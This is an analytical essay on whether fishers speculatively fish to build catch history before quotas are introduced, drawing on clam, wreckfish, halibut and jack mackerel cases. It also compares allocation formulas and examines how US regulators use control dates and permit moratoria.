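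The boat counts are firmer, but they have other possible explanations. Surf clams became more plentiful during the talks. According to the 2003 paper, average abundance rose by 21%, the surf clam TAC by 44% and landings by 31%. The limit on hours also gave owners a reason to use more boats. From 1987 each boat could make only 25 surf clam trips a year, of six hours each, so anyone who wanted more fishing time needed another boat, whether or not quotas were coming.

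Quahogs are also a poor comparison because many of the same boats fished for both quahogs and surf clams. In 1986, 70 of the 146 active boats fished for both, and only two fished for quahogs alone. The number of boats landing quahogs rose from a median of 47 before the talks to 69 during them, a larger proportional increase than in surf clams. So if reactivated boats are the sign of a rush, the bigger rush was in quahogs, where nobody expected quotas.

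This could still be a result of speculation in surf clams. Owners who had brought a boat back to build surf clam history had reason to send it out for quahogs on days when it could not dredge surf clams. In that case the extra boats would have held down productivity in both fisheries, and the comparison would understate the effect. But the quahog TAC also rose by 44%, and quahogs need large boats. Owners may have brought their large boats back mainly for quahogs and landed some surf clams as well. Both accounts fit the change in the fleet from 1983 to 1986, when the number of boats working both fisheries rose by 42 and the number working surf clams alone fell by 15.

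There is also little sign of fishing at a loss. The 2003 paper sets labour costs at 33% of revenue, which implies revenue of about $37 million a year in surf clams during the talks, in 1999 dollars. Fuel, labour and gear cost about $18 million. The fleet made a loss, of roughly $3 million, only if the cost of the boats is included, and by that measure it had lost about $13 million a year before the talks. These figures are averages, so some reactivated boats could still have lost money on every trip.

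Brandt's dissertation also reports the number of bushels landed per hour relative to the size of the stock. For surf clams it rose from 4.5 in 1980–84 to 12.7 in 1985–88, while for quahogs it rose only from 6.5 to 7.3. A rush for history could explain the surf clam increase, but not why the rate stayed between about 11 and 14 through the 1990s, when landings no longer earned any quota. Something more lasting than speculation must have raised it.

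The clam study makes a good case that owners had the motive and the idle boats to speculate, and some probably did. It does not reliably estimate how much they speculated.

### Later studies of the same clams

Brandt (2007), in *Evaluating tradable property rights for natural resources*, returned to how firms enter and leave an industry around a change of rules. The working paper of the same title argues that industry-wide comparisons mix two effects of quotas: surplus boats leave, and the remaining firms may become more or less efficient. If the least productive third of a fleet retires, average productivity rises even if no remaining crew fishes better. Different kinds of firms also enter and leave at different rates while regulators are negotiating, so the fleet just before quotas begin is not typical.

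The estimated gain depends as much on when the comparison ends as on when it begins. Walden, Kirkley and colleagues (2012), in *Productivity Change under an Individual Transferable Quota Management System*, followed the clam fleet from 1981 to 2008, thirteen years beyond Brandt's last observation. They used a Malmquist index, which measures how far boats are from the best performance in the fleet and how that best performance changes over time. They found that the fleet did not sustain its productivity gains, and suggest this was because the clams had shifted location and boats could not reach more productive grounds. Brandt's 1990–95 average may therefore reflect a short-lived peak, and even the smaller estimate of the gain may be too high for the long run.

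Natividad (2016), in *Quotas, Productivity, and Prices*, criticises both Brandt's 2007 paper and Walden and colleagues for having no control group to isolate the effect of quotas. Natividad's own study of Peruvian anchovy had one, because the south of the country adopted quotas a few months after the rest. The quota formula used catches from 2004 to 2007, before the government announced the reform in 2008, so a rush after the announcement could not have earned more quota. Natividad found no increase in the amount of fish that ships or firms caught relative to their inputs. Firms gained from much higher anchovy prices instead. These results from an anchovy fishery cannot settle what happened in the clam fishery, but they are another reason not to assume that quotas always raise physical productivity.

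### Wreckfish

The South Atlantic wreckfish fishery grew much faster than either clam fishery. Wreckfish are deep-water fish sold as a substitute for snapper and grouper. The National Research Council reports that two boats fished for them in 1987 and that 80 had permits by 1991. The catch rose from 29,000 pounds in 1987 to more than 4 million in 1990. Managers set a control date in 1990 and introduced individual quotas in 1992.

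Some of the later entrants may well have wanted catch history, but most of this growth would probably have happened anyway. The fishery was new, the fish had a ready market, and boats from the snapper, grouper and shrimp fleets could switch to it. Catches had already grown more than a hundredfold by the year of the control date. Permits are also a weak measure of fishing, because an owner may take one out just to be able to fish later. Without the costs of individual boats or a similar fishery for comparison, we cannot tell from the totals whether boats were rushing for quota or had simply found a profitable fish. The same doubt applies to the growth in Pacific whiting landings after 2003 and to the expansion of jack mackerel fishing in the South Pacific.

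### A possible rush before a closure

Better data exist for a case in which fishers had a different reason to hurry. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) studied the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a California-sized stretch of ocean belonging to the island nation of Kiribati. The government closed it to commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. Boats that fished there before the closure could not earn a future quota, but they could catch fish that would soon be off limits.

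McDermott and colleagues used satellite tracking to estimate daily fishing hours from 2012 to 2016 in the protected area and, for comparison, in the waters around Kiribati's Line and Gilbert Islands. Those waters are 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, and boats there catch mostly the same species of tuna. Fishing in the two areas followed nearly the same trend until August 2013. The earliest online mention they found of a full closure dates from 1 September 2013. After that, fishing rose in the protected area but not in the comparison waters. They estimate the increase at 130% and calculate that the extra fishing cancelled out the first year and a half of the ban.

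This design is much stronger than the clam study's. The observations are daily, the areas followed similar trends before the news, and the gap between them opened soon after it. The result also held after adjusting for sea temperature and time of year. But McDermott and colleagues could not observe what captains expected or how many fish there were, and a search result is a rough guide to when the industry heard of the closure.

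In *Unraveling the blue paradox*, Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018) reject the explanation and attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They point out that fishing also surged in other countries' waters and on the high seas. This is a serious objection, because El Niño can move tuna across the ocean, and adjusting for the temperature of each area may not capture that movement. The comparison waters also lie on both sides of the protected area, so a gain on one side could offset a loss on the other. The increase in fishing seems real, but its cause is still disputed.

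If the closure did cause the rush, then boats rushed with no quota to gain, which makes a rush for quota easier to believe, though its size would still be unknown. In theory, the last trip under open access only just pays, so news of a closure should give boats little reason to make more. McDermott and colleagues suggest that this theory may fail here because access to the area was partly restricted and some fleets knew the waters better than others.

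### David Bevan's contrary testimony

David Bevan, a senior official in Canada's fisheries department, told a parliamentary committee that he could not recall a case in which fishermen had invested ahead of individual quotas to get a bigger share. In his testimony, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he called such an investment "pretty risky" because an owner who received less quota than expected might not have enough to run the new boat. Fishermen would also have to know in advance that catch history was going to count. Bevan thought that owners in the lobster fishery had spent heavily because they wanted to catch more, without future quotas in mind.

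Bevan was speaking from memory, and an official could easily miss a rush that looked like ordinary competition. He mentioned the halibut and black cod fisheries on Canada's west coast, where the last open seasons had shrunk to nine days in one and fourteen in the other. He described quotas there as a way out of an unacceptable situation. With boats already fishing that hard, a few more that were fishing for history would have been hard to notice.

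Brandt's dissertation suggests that the prospect of quotas kept some halibut boat owners in British Columbia from leaving the fishery. In 1990, 70% of the fishermen voted for individual quotas, which began in 1991. Most of each boat's allocation depended on its best annual catch in the previous four years. A study by Quentin Grafton, Dale Squires and Kevin Fox estimated that the fleet became less efficient between 1988 and 1991 and more efficient by 1994. Brandt attributes this pattern to inefficient owners who stayed to collect quota that they could later sell. The number of boats fell by 20% from 1991 to 1993 and by another 11% the following year. However, Brandt infers the owners' motive from the timing, and few of the changes in efficiency were statistically significant.

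Bevan's point about risk is convincing for an owner who would have to borrow money for a new boat, but much less so for one who already owns an idle boat with a permit, or who only has to put off retirement for a year or two.

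## Choosing the years and the formula

An owner has little reason to send out an idle boat if the allocation formula gives hardly any credit for a late burst of fishing. Regulators control that credit by choosing which years count and how to combine the catches from those years. An invented fishery with three owners shows how much these choices matter. A lands the same amount every year, B fishes little until the last year and then fishes hard, and C stops after two years.

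| Tonnes landed | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 300 | 500 |
| C | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The same landings produce very different quota shares under different formulas. The last column below compares B's share with the share B would have received if B had landed the usual 50 tonnes in year 5.

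| Formula | A | B | C | Points B gains from the surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five years | 35.7% | 35.7% | 28.6% | 14 |
| Years 1 to 4 only | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| Years 3 to 5 only | 42.9% | 57.1% | 0% | 24 |
| Each owner's best three years | 27.3% | 36.4% | 36.4% | 19 |
| Each owner's best single year | 16.7% | 50% | 33.3% | 36 |
| All years except each owner's best | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
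| Half by all five years, half equally | 34.5% | 34.5% | 31% | 7 |

The earlier method for valuing a tonne of catch history also works for B's whole surge. Suppose the TAC is 300 tonnes, quota earns $1,000 a tonne each year, the discount rate is 8%, and B loses $300 on each of the 250 extra tonnes. The surge then costs B $75,000. If year 5 counts and all five years are weighted equally, the surge earns B quota worth about $524,000, so it pays if the chance of year 5 counting is above 14%. Under the best-single-year formula, the quota is worth about $1.34 million and the threshold falls to 6%. Sharing half the quota equally and allocating the rest by the five-year formula raises the threshold from 14% to 29%.

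### Old years or recent ones

Leaving out year 5 removes the reward for B's surge, but C, who has not fished for three years, then gets as much quota as A. Old years are safer from speculation because nobody can change what they caught then, but they give quota to people who have left the fishery and little or none to people who have just arrived. If only the last three years count, C gets nothing and B gets more than half the quota, mostly for one year's work.

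American regulators cannot ignore recent fishing, because federal law requires them to consider "present participation", among other factors, when they limit access to a fishery. They can meet this requirement by using recent years to decide who qualifies and a different set of years to decide how much each qualifier gets. In the example, the regulator could require a landing in years 3 to 5 but measure history over years 1 to 4. C would drop out, A would get two-thirds of the quota, and B would get one-third, with no credit for its surge.

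The weakness of this approach is that C could restore all 400 tonnes of its history, and a 40% share, by landing a single fish in year 3. That may be unfair to A and B, but it hardly affects the stock, so it does much less harm than B's speculation.

A longer qualifying period makes each year's catch count for less, but fleets change over time. Of the roughly 8,000 vessel owners who fished for halibut off Alaska between 1984 and 1990, only 9% took part in all seven years, according to the final rule in the Federal Register. Counting every year of a long period equally would give many full-time owners small shares because they had started recently.

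Basing quotas on future years carries the greatest risk of speculative fishing. If a regulator announces that the next three years will count, owners know which years matter and have time to buy boats. The Alaskan council decided against using 1992 and 1993 because it expected that doing so would draw in people with no history in the fishery. Using future years appeals because everyone gets the same notice and nobody loses out over a date they could not have known about. But that fairness is questionable if it leads everyone to spend money on fishing that nobody would otherwise want to do.

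### All years or the best few

Dropping an owner's worst years protects owners who were ill or whose boat sank. It also makes a surge more valuable, because each year that still counts determines a larger share of the quota. B gains 14 points when all five years count, 19 when the best three count and 36 when only the best one does. British Columbia's halibut formula came close to counting only the best year.

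The incentive also varies between owners. C has already landed 200 tonnes in a year, so under the best-single-year formula the first 200 tonnes that C lands in year 5 add nothing. B has never landed more than 50 tonnes in a year, so B gains credit from the 51st tonne. The formula therefore most strongly encourages a surge by owners of idle boats, who have poor catch records and a lot of unused fishing capacity.

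A regulator worried about speculation could instead drop each owner's best year. B's surge would then earn no quota, even if year 5 was in the qualifying period. B could surge in two years, but that would cost about twice as much and only the smaller surge would count. The formula also penalizes honest owners whose fishing is irregular. Half of C's landings would not count, and an owner who fished in only one year would get no quota.

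### Landings, boats and people

Regulators can also base allocations on vessel size, either instead of landings or alongside them. Size is harder to change at short notice, and owners do not need to catch extra fish to get credit for it. But this rewards owners of large boats in a fishery that probably has too many already. Suppose the boats of A, B and C measure 20, 20 and 60 tons, and the regulator bases 80% of the allocation on landings over all five years and 20% on size, as in the surf clam fishery. B's surge then adds only 11 percentage points to its share, but C gets the largest share, 34.9%, despite having stopped fishing.

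The Alaskan council rejected vessel size because small boats sometimes catch more than large ones. The government also considered investment a reasonable sign of participation, but thought the figures would be harder to obtain and verify than landings.

Regulators must also decide whether catch history belongs to the boat or to the person who ran it as a business. Surf clam quota went with the boat. In Alaska, credit went to whoever owned or leased the boat when it landed the fish, and a leaseholder's landings did not count for the owner. If B had bought C's boat after year 2, boat-based credit over all five years would give B 64.3% of the quota. Person-based credit would give B 35.7% and C 28.6%.

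Boat-based credit creates a market in old boats with good catch records. Buying history is better for the fish stock than fishing for it, because the purchase transfers existing credit without anyone catching more fish. Person-based credit lets an owner concentrate fishing on one efficient boat without losing history, though it can leave quota with people who sold their boats years ago.

Neither method gives anything to crew. Some opponents of the Alaskan plan objected that it would put the whole resource in the hands of 20% of the workforce. Opponents wanted to credit crew members with their average share of the catch, but the council turned this down. Crew members with at least 150 days of fishing experience could buy quota later, but their employers got it free.

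### Equal shares and auctions

Sharing half the quota equally halves B's gain from the surge, but it lets owners gain just by being counted as participants. With three owners, each gets 16.7% of the total for qualifying. If a fourth person qualifies with a negligible landing, that person receives about 12.5%, while B had to land 250 extra tonnes to gain 7 points. An equal share therefore needs a strict test of who qualifies, or people will enter with tiny landings or divide one business among several relatives.

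Auctioning half the quota also reduces B's gain to 7 points, without rewarding people for entering. A and B would each receive 17.9% of the total quota free, and C would receive 14.3%. The more quota is auctioned, the less catch history is worth. The obstacle is again getting the owners to consent.

### The Alaskan halibut and sablefish formula

The final rule for halibut and sablefish, a deep-water fish also sold as black cod, combined several of these choices. It covered boats using "fixed gear", mainly lines of baited hooks, and it worked in three steps:

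1. **Who qualified.** A person had to have owned or leased a vessel that made a legal landing of halibut or sablefish with fixed gear at any time in 1988, 1989 or 1990.
2. **How much history they had.** For halibut, the government added up the person's landings in their best five of the seven years from 1984 to 1990. For sablefish, it used the best five of the six years from 1985 to 1990. It did this separately for each fishing area, and each pound became one unit of quota share.
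3. **How much they could land each year.** The government divided the person's units by everyone's units for that species and area, and multiplied the result by the area's catch limit for fixed gear, after setting aside a reserve for villages in western Alaska where the programme provided one.

The rule expressed quota share in units rather than percentages because successful appeals would change the total, and owners would find it awkward to trade percentages that kept changing.

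According to the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the formula drops poor years because the council wanted to reward long and consistent participation without punishing people for bad weather, injury, illness or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which polluted part of the Alaskan coast in 1989. Halibut owners could drop two years and sablefish owners only one, because the halibut fleet had more small boats and its seasons were extremely short. When a season lasts 24 hours, a boat can lose most of a year's landings to one storm or engine failure.

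Pautzke and Oliver give a similar reason for accepting a landing in any of three years as proof of participation. An owner might have missed a year because of sickness, a sinking or the spill. The council did not go back further because that would have let in more people who had since left the fishery. One critic complained that this shut out about 2,500 halibut participants, mostly with small vessels. The government replied that the mix of vessel sizes was roughly the same before, during and after the three years, so it saw no bias towards large boats.

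The formula favoured long-standing owners less than the council's talk of consistency suggests. An owner who landed 100 tonnes in each of the seven years received the same halibut quota as one who entered in 1986 and landed 100 tonnes in each of five years. If all seven years had counted, the longer-standing owner would have received 58% of their combined quota instead of 50%.

It also gave newcomers more reason than established owners to fish in the final year. An owner who already had five years of 100 tonnes earned no extra history from the first 100 tonnes landed in 1990, because that year would only replace an equal one, while a newcomer earned credit for every tonne. But someone who fished only in 1990 received a yearly quota of only about a fifth of that year's landings, so a last-minute entry was much less rewarding than it would have been under a best-year formula.

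The council ended the period in 1990 partly to prevent speculation, as the final rule says, but also because its data for 1991 were incomplete when it voted that December. Fishermen later challenged the choice of years in court. Fishing in 1991 could affect only the size of boat on which an owner's quota could be used, not how much quota the owner received. If an owner fished that year before 26 September, the boat used then determined the vessel size class for the quota. The council had created these classes to stop quota from moving to large boats.

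### The rush for South Pacific jack mackerel

The jack mackerel fishery shows what can happen when countries expect current and future fishing to count towards their quotas. Jack mackerel is a small, oily fish that people eat widely in Africa, though much of the catch becomes feed for farmed fish and pigs. It lives off Chile and Peru and far out into international waters, where no organisation had authority to limit the catch. In 2006 Australia, New Zealand and Chile started talks to create one, the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO).

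According to a January 2012 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, SPRFMO decided at the outset to base each country's future quota on the tonnage of the ships that country deployed from 2007 to 2009. Fleets from Asia, Europe and Latin America hurried south to establish claims to quota. One Dutch company brought the *Annelies Ilena*, a 14,000-ton trawler that was then the largest fishing vessel in the world. By 2010, SPRFMO counted 75 vessels in the region.

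Gerard van Balsfoort, who led an association of European trawler companies, said it looked as though too many ships would go, but that if anyone decided too late, regulators "could have closed the gate". His statement is direct evidence of motive, which the clam study lacked.

The number of ships is weaker evidence. A count of 75 in 2010 means little without a comparable count from before the talks. Some of those ships would have come anyway, because governments in Europe and Asia had subsidised fuel and shipbuilding for years, and trawlers that had depleted other waters needed somewhere to fish.

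SPRFMO's documents also differ from the investigation's account of the rules. Under the interim measures of SPRFMO (2007), countries agreed to keep the total tonnage of their fleets in 2008 and 2009 at or below the level recorded in 2007. They adopted this limit on 4 May 2007, according to SPRFMO's *Report on Interim Management Measures*, so they had almost eight months left to raise the 2007 figure. Environmental activists and some industry representatives were immediately concerned that the limit would put the fish under more pressure, as EcoAméricas reported in *Nations to rein in South Pacific bottom trawling*.

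The period then got longer. The chair's 2009 draft would have let countries keep any ships that had actively fished in 2007, 2008 or 2009, and the measure for 2013 used the same three years to limit tonnage. This helped countries that arrived late. According to SPRFMO's *Report on participants fishing pelagic stocks in 2007*, Russia reported that it did no fishing of this kind in the area that year. The original agreement would have set its limit at zero, but the later wording let it count any ships that fished there in 2008 or 2009.

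SPRFMO's 2013 measure divided the catch itself, a total of 360,000 tonnes, in proportion to what each country caught in 2010, rather than by fleet tonnage or those three years. Fleet tonnage still mattered indirectly, because a country with a fleet already in the region was best placed to land fish in 2010. Using 2010 catches also gave countries a reason to dispute that year's records, and Russia and Peru both claimed what seemed to be the same 40,000 tonnes.

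The choice of year made a large difference to the European Union. According to the investigation, EU ships caught more than 111,000 tonnes in 2009, about 40% less in 2010 and 2,261 tonnes in 2011. An allocation based on 2011 catches would have given the EU almost nothing. SPRFMO's choice preserved much of the claim European shipowners had gone south to establish, though by then there were far fewer fish to share.

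### How much the rush harmed the stock

Scientists estimated that the jack mackerel stock fell by 63% from 2006 to 2011, according to an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity. The rush happened in those years, but it probably was not the main cause of the decline. In the same investigation, the Center reported that the stock fell from about 30 million tonnes to less than 3 million over two decades. If both estimates measure the stock in the same way, it had already dropped to roughly 8 million tonnes by 2006, so about four-fifths of the loss came before the talks could have had any effect.

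Chile's fleet also caught far more than the newcomers. It landed over 4 million tonnes in 1995, and 72% of all the jack mackerel caught in the southern Pacific from 2000 to 2010. In 2009 the country's fisheries institute recommended a quota of 750,000 tonnes, but the authorities approved 1.4 million. The extra 650,000 tonnes was nearly six times what European Union ships caught that year. Some of the pressure for high quotas came from Chilean companies that already held fishing rights, and was unrelated to building catch history for SPRFMO.

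Van Balsfoort attributed part of the decline to natural cycles, but accepted that the whole fleet, including his own members, had fished too hard when the stock was vulnerable. This is plausible, because the numbers of small schooling fish can vary widely with ocean conditions, and a rush does more damage during a poor period. But natural variation does not excuse the allocation rule, because regulators cannot know in advance whether the years they choose will be good for the fish.

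The stock has since recovered strongly. SPRFMO's *CMM 01 2025 Trachurus murphyi* (2025) set a total catch of 1,419,119 tonnes, almost four times the 2013 limit, and listed a fixed tonnage for each member. In January 2026 Chile described the stock as healthy and proposed basing the new total on the 2025 figure and SPRFMO's 15% limit on yearly changes, which together would allow at most about 1.63 million tonnes. Members adopted a revised measure in March, and it became binding on 5 June 2026.

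The recovery could mean that van Balsfoort was right about natural cycles, but it also followed a sharp cut in the permitted catch, and the two explanations are hard to separate. It does show that the stock had not collapsed beyond repair, despite the fears of some scientists who called for a five-year fishing ban in 2012.

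## Announcing a control date

A formula that leaves out the latest landings discourages speculative fishing only if owners expect it while they are still deciding how much to fish. Councils tend to choose their formulas too late for that. The Alaskan council voted for its halibut formula in December 1991, almost a year after the last landings that counted. Regulators can warn owners earlier by announcing a control date, after which landings or permits may not count. They often do this years before they choose a formula or even decide whether to have quotas.

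### The American procedure

In the United States, a regional council usually votes for a control date at the meeting where it agrees to study new limits on a fishery. It then asks the National Marine Fisheries Service to publish the date in the Federal Register. The service publishes it in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, the earliest and least formal step towards a federal regulation. An agency can issue this notice before it has decided whether to regulate.

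In the notice, the service warns that people who enter the fishery or add to their landings after the date may get no credit for it. It often advises them to keep their records, because an owner might have to prove a landing many years later.

The notice is not binding. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Summary of Control Dates for Limiting Entry in Pacific Council Managed Fisheries* (2024), the council may later choose a different date, design a programme that uses no date, or leave the fishery as it is. Fishing before the date does not guarantee quota either. An owner with twenty years of landings could receive none if the council based the allocation on something other than landings, and an owner who started the day after the control date could receive some.

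Because the notice is weak, the service can issue it fairly easily. The government classes the Pacific council's notices as "not significant" under the executive order on White House review of regulations. A binding freeze on entry is much harder to get, as the failure of the halibut moratorium in 1983 showed.

A council can exclude late landings without a control date by choosing earlier qualifying years. But announcing one warns fishermen, which makes the exclusion fairer. The warning probably also helps the council answer latecomers who point out that federal law requires it to consider present participation.

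### Bering Sea cod in 2023

A recent notice for Pacific cod, for example, covered boats at least 60 feet long that catch cod in pots in the Bering Sea and around the Aleutian Islands, along with boats that also process their catch on board. In June 2023 some of the owners asked the North Pacific council for help. Cod limits were falling, but more licence holders were fishing. Boats were racing each other, often in unsafe conditions, and could not control how much crab they caught by accident, and the seasons kept getting shorter.

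These boats already needed a special licence. In the Federal Register's *Control Date for Pacific Cod by Catcher Vessels* (2023), the service counted 50 such licences for catcher vessels and seven for processing boats in the Bering Sea, so most new competitors would have been people who held a latent licence or bought one. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council asked its staff for data on a possible quota programme. It also announced in its *June 2023 Newsletter* (2023) that it had "established a control date of June 11, 2023".

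The service published the notice on 1 August and made that day the control date instead. It reasoned that the notice could not apply to the 51 days since the council's decision, because it could warn people only about the future. It thought the gap was short enough to preserve most of the deterrent effect. It also wrote that the control date imposed no "legal obligations, requirements, or expectations". The service received one public comment.

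An owner who started fishing in July 2023, after the council's date but before the service's, could not have known whether their catch would count, because the council was free to use either date or neither.

In the end it didn't matter, because the council did not go ahead with a quota programme. It reviewed a first discussion paper a year later but chose no options to analyse. Instead it asked for a second paper on seven topics, including crab limits, monitoring and openings for new entrants (North Pacific Fishery Management Council, *June 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). It read the second paper in October 2025 and took no further action. The council's *October 2025 Newsletter* (2025) gives two reasons: the fisheries service had new priorities and very little capacity to develop a quota programme, and people active in the fishery had testified against one.

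Anyone who fished at a loss after June 2023, hoping for a later control date, gained nothing by it. But the warning may also have deterred people who wanted to catch cod for the money. Those who stayed out because the council might later exclude them gave up more than two years of fishing for a programme that was never created. A council that sets a control date and then takes no further action can discourage ordinary entry as well as speculative entry, for little benefit.

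The council added that its decision was not a judgement on the merits of quotas. If it considers quotas again, it will have to decide whether a 2023 control date still makes sense.

### Fair notice against a last-minute rush

The service has not always required control dates to be in the future. On the Pacific coast, they have often fallen months before the official notice. On 26 April 2018 the service published a control date of 15 September 2017 for "gear switching", in which boats use other gear to catch quota from the trawl programme. The Pacific council's list gives a clear notice date for 11 of its control dates. In each case the notice came at least six weeks after the control date, and the median gap was 83 days.

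In a more recent example, the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council asked in February 2025 for a control date for boats that take paying passengers fishing for summer flounder, scup, black sea bass and bluefish. According to its *February 2025 Council Meeting Summary* (2025), the control date would be published "as soon as possible". The notice appeared in the Federal Register (2025) more than six months later, and the service kept the February date.

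| Fishery | Control date | Official notice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific sardine, mackerel and similar species | 5 November 1997 | 17 December 1997 | 42 days |
| Pacific groundfish | 9 April 1998 | 6 October 1998 | 180 days |
| Pacific tuna, billfish and sharks | 9 March 2000 | 31 May 2000 | 83 days |
| Western Gulf of Alaska trawl | 1 March 2013 | 21 March 2013 | 20 days |
| Pacific trawl gear switching | 15 September 2017 | 26 April 2018 | 223 days |
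| Bering Sea cod pots | 1 August 2023 | 1 August 2023 | None |
| Mid-Atlantic passenger fishing boats | 11 February 2025 | 25 August 2025 | 195 days |

These decisions seem inconsistent with the service's reasoning on cod. If a control date can never be earlier than the notice announcing it, the Mid-Atlantic date should have been 25 August. The inconsistency may not matter much in law, because a control date has no effect until a later regulation uses it. A court would presumably consider whether that regulation was reasonable, and the length of the gap would be only one factor.

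The gap matters more for how people behave. In the earlier invented fishery, an extra tonne of catch history is worth $2,450 if it counts, and boats lose $300 catching it. Suppose quotas are 50% likely, and the council announces on 1 June that landings will count until 31 July. Each extra tonne landed in those two months brings quota with an expected value of $1,225. A boat that lands 50 extra tonnes loses $15,000 on the fishing but gains quota with an expected value of $61,250, so the announcement in effect encourages boats to race for catch until the end of July.

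If the council announces on 31 July that the control date was 1 June, nobody can respond by landing more fish before the cut-off. But an owner who bought a boat in late June, without knowing the council was considering limits, may have put their savings into a fishery that will later exclude them.

Advance notice also helps some people more than others. An established owner with an idle boat can use two months' warning, while someone who still has to find a boat and a licence probably can't. Backdating is hardest on people outside the industry, because regular participants hear about a council vote within days, while outsiders may only see the official notice. The usual compromise is to use the date of the council's vote, which is public even if the official notice comes later. This still allows some rush beforehand, since people can often predict the vote.

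The 2013 control date for trawlers in the western Gulf of Alaska was a cleverer compromise. In February, the North Pacific council decided to develop a quota programme there, partly because boats that slowed down to avoid halibut and salmon lost other fish to boats that didn't. It chose 1 March as the control date because most of the year's fishing would be over by then. The National Marine Fisheries Service published the date in the Federal Register on 21 March, arguing that this was late enough not to cause a rush and early enough not to hurt anyone who had fished since 1 March.

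That seems right only if the fishery has a short season early in the year, not if the three weeks fall in the middle of a season. Governments in the South Pacific jack mackerel talks instead left shipowners almost eight months to enlarge their fleets.

### How the Pacific council has used control dates

The Pacific council's list of control dates has 15 entries, dated from 1997 to 2017, and covers most of the main commercial fisheries the council manages. Two entries refer to regulations rather than ordinary warnings, but control dates are still a routine tool for this council, which is one of eight.

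The council's clearest explanation for using a control date concerns tuna, billfish and sharks. In 2000 it was writing its first management plan for these species and had not decided whether to limit entry, but people urged it to set a control date anyway. The council knew that work on a new plan often sets off "a rush to enter" the fishery, because people expect past participation to decide who gets a permit. It also worried that tighter limits on groundfish and salmon would push boats into tuna fishing. The council was drawing on general experience rather than a count of boats, but its account fits what the halibut council's two senior officials described in Alaska.

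Some of the dates had little to do with catch history. In 1999 the council was worried about boats from the Alaskan pollock fishery. The new American Fisheries Act had let those boats form cooperatives, so they no longer had to race for pollock and had time to fish elsewhere. West coast fishers feared they would come south. The council set a control date of 16 September 1999 and agreed to develop restrictions on boats without enough history before it. For whiting delivered to shore, for example, a boat would have needed 50 tonnes of landings since the start of 1994. These boats might have come south just to catch fish, but a control date works against them in the same way as against speculators.

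Other dates concerned who owned permits. In 2000 the council proposed that nobody should hold more than three sablefish permits of a certain type. Owners who already had more than three on 1 November could keep them but not buy others. The service did not publish that date until the following April. Announcing it in advance would have given people a good reason to buy a fourth permit in October.

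The list also shows that the council has used its right to choose another date. It set a control date of 5 November 1999 for the part of the groundfish fishery that was still open to anyone. In 2006 it set a new one for the same part, again to discourage new entrants. An owner who had ignored the first warning and started fishing in 2001 had therefore started before the new date. The council had been firmer in 1998, announcing that any new groundfish programme would disregard catches after 9 April of that year, but in November 2003 it set a new control date for individual quotas in the groundfish trawl fishery, which includes Pacific whiting.

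Other control dates did hold. In November 1997 the council warned people against entering the fishery for sardine, mackerel and similar species. When it later limited entry, a boat had to have landed at least 100 tonnes between 1 January 1993 and the control date of 5 November 1997 to qualify for a permit. A boat that arrived in 1998 could sell its fish, but that catch didn't count towards a permit.

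### Whether control dates deter anyone

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of a control date with a comparison group. Councils and the service regularly describe deterrence as the purpose of a control date, but that doesn't show that it works. Most of the evidence comes from single fisheries after a control date, and we can't learn much from it.

The Alaskan halibut fishery is a discouraging case because speculators kept entering it after the 1978 cut-off date. But halibut prices had also risen, and nobody knows how many more boats would have entered without the date.

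The Atlantic scallop fishery has the same problem. The New England council set a control date of 1 November 2004 for small boats with "general category" permits, which were then open to anyone, and later used that date to decide who qualified for quota. These boats still landed more scallops in 2005 than in 2004. Scallops were plentiful and fetched high prices at the time, so landings might have risen even faster without the control date, and the increase doesn't show that it failed.

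Simple before-and-after comparisons can make control dates look more effective than they are. Councils usually set a date when a fishery is growing unusually fast, and such growth tends to slow by itself. If 40 boats enter in the year before a control date and 15 in the year after, the date might have kept 25 boats out, or the most interested owners might already have arrived. The announcement also makes quotas seem more likely, which encourages speculation, and a before-and-after count can't separate this from the effect of the date itself.

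A better study would compare the fishery with a similar one that had no control date. The cod notice applied only to pot boats of at least 60 feet, so smaller pot boats might be a useful comparison group. They fish for the same species and face similar prices, but they work under different licences and catch limits. There are also only 57 large-boat licences, so a few owners' decisions could change the result.

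The Mid-Atlantic date looks more promising to study. In 2025 anyone with a valid vessel registration could apply for the passenger-boat permits, and the government has the application dates. A researcher could count new permits before the February vote, between the vote and the August notice, and after the notice, and compare these counts with those for passenger-boat permits in other fisheries. A rise between February and August would suggest that the vote prompted people to get permits before the rules changed, regardless of the official control date.

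Such a rise would not be surprising, because applying for a permit is cheap. Suppose an application costs $200 in time and fees, and a permit would be worth $10,000 if the council later limited their number. Applying then makes sense if the chance that the council lets latecomers in is more than 2%, and no ordinary control date could push the chance that low. Landing fish at a loss to build catch history costs much more, and buying a new boat to do it costs more still, so control dates should work best against those. They should hardly affect an owner who can fish at a profit anyway, since that owner loses nothing by continuing and gains some catch history if the council adopts a later date.

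On this reasoning, a control date probably reduces the most wasteful kinds of speculation but does little to stop many of the cheaper kinds. It can still be worth announcing even if it deters few people. Whether or not the 1997 date kept any boats out of the sardine fishery, the council could still refuse credit for later landings and point out that it had warned everyone.

### Permit moratoria and investment warnings

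A moratorium on new permits is stronger than a control date because it stops new boats from fishing. New Zealand stopped issuing new permits for its inshore fisheries in 1982, four years before it introduced IFQs there. Anyone who wanted to enter and build catch history then had to buy out someone already in the fishery. This removes the 2% problem because newcomers can no longer apply for a cheap permit.

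But a moratorium doesn't stop owners from using latent permits, so the number of active surf clam boats could rise during a licence freeze. The cod fishery also had a fixed pool of licences, and licence owners were still complaining in 2023 about how many were in use. A freeze can even bring latent permits back into use, because someone who wants to fish but can't get a new permit can buy one from an owner who never planned to fish.

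A moratorium keeps out people without a permit, while a control date reduces the reward for extra fishing by those who have one. A council worried about speculation would ideally want both, but in the United States it can set a control date much sooner. If a moratorium takes a year or more to approve, people can apply for permits in the meantime, unless the council backdates it. So a council that wants a moratorium still needs a control date to discourage speculation during the wait.

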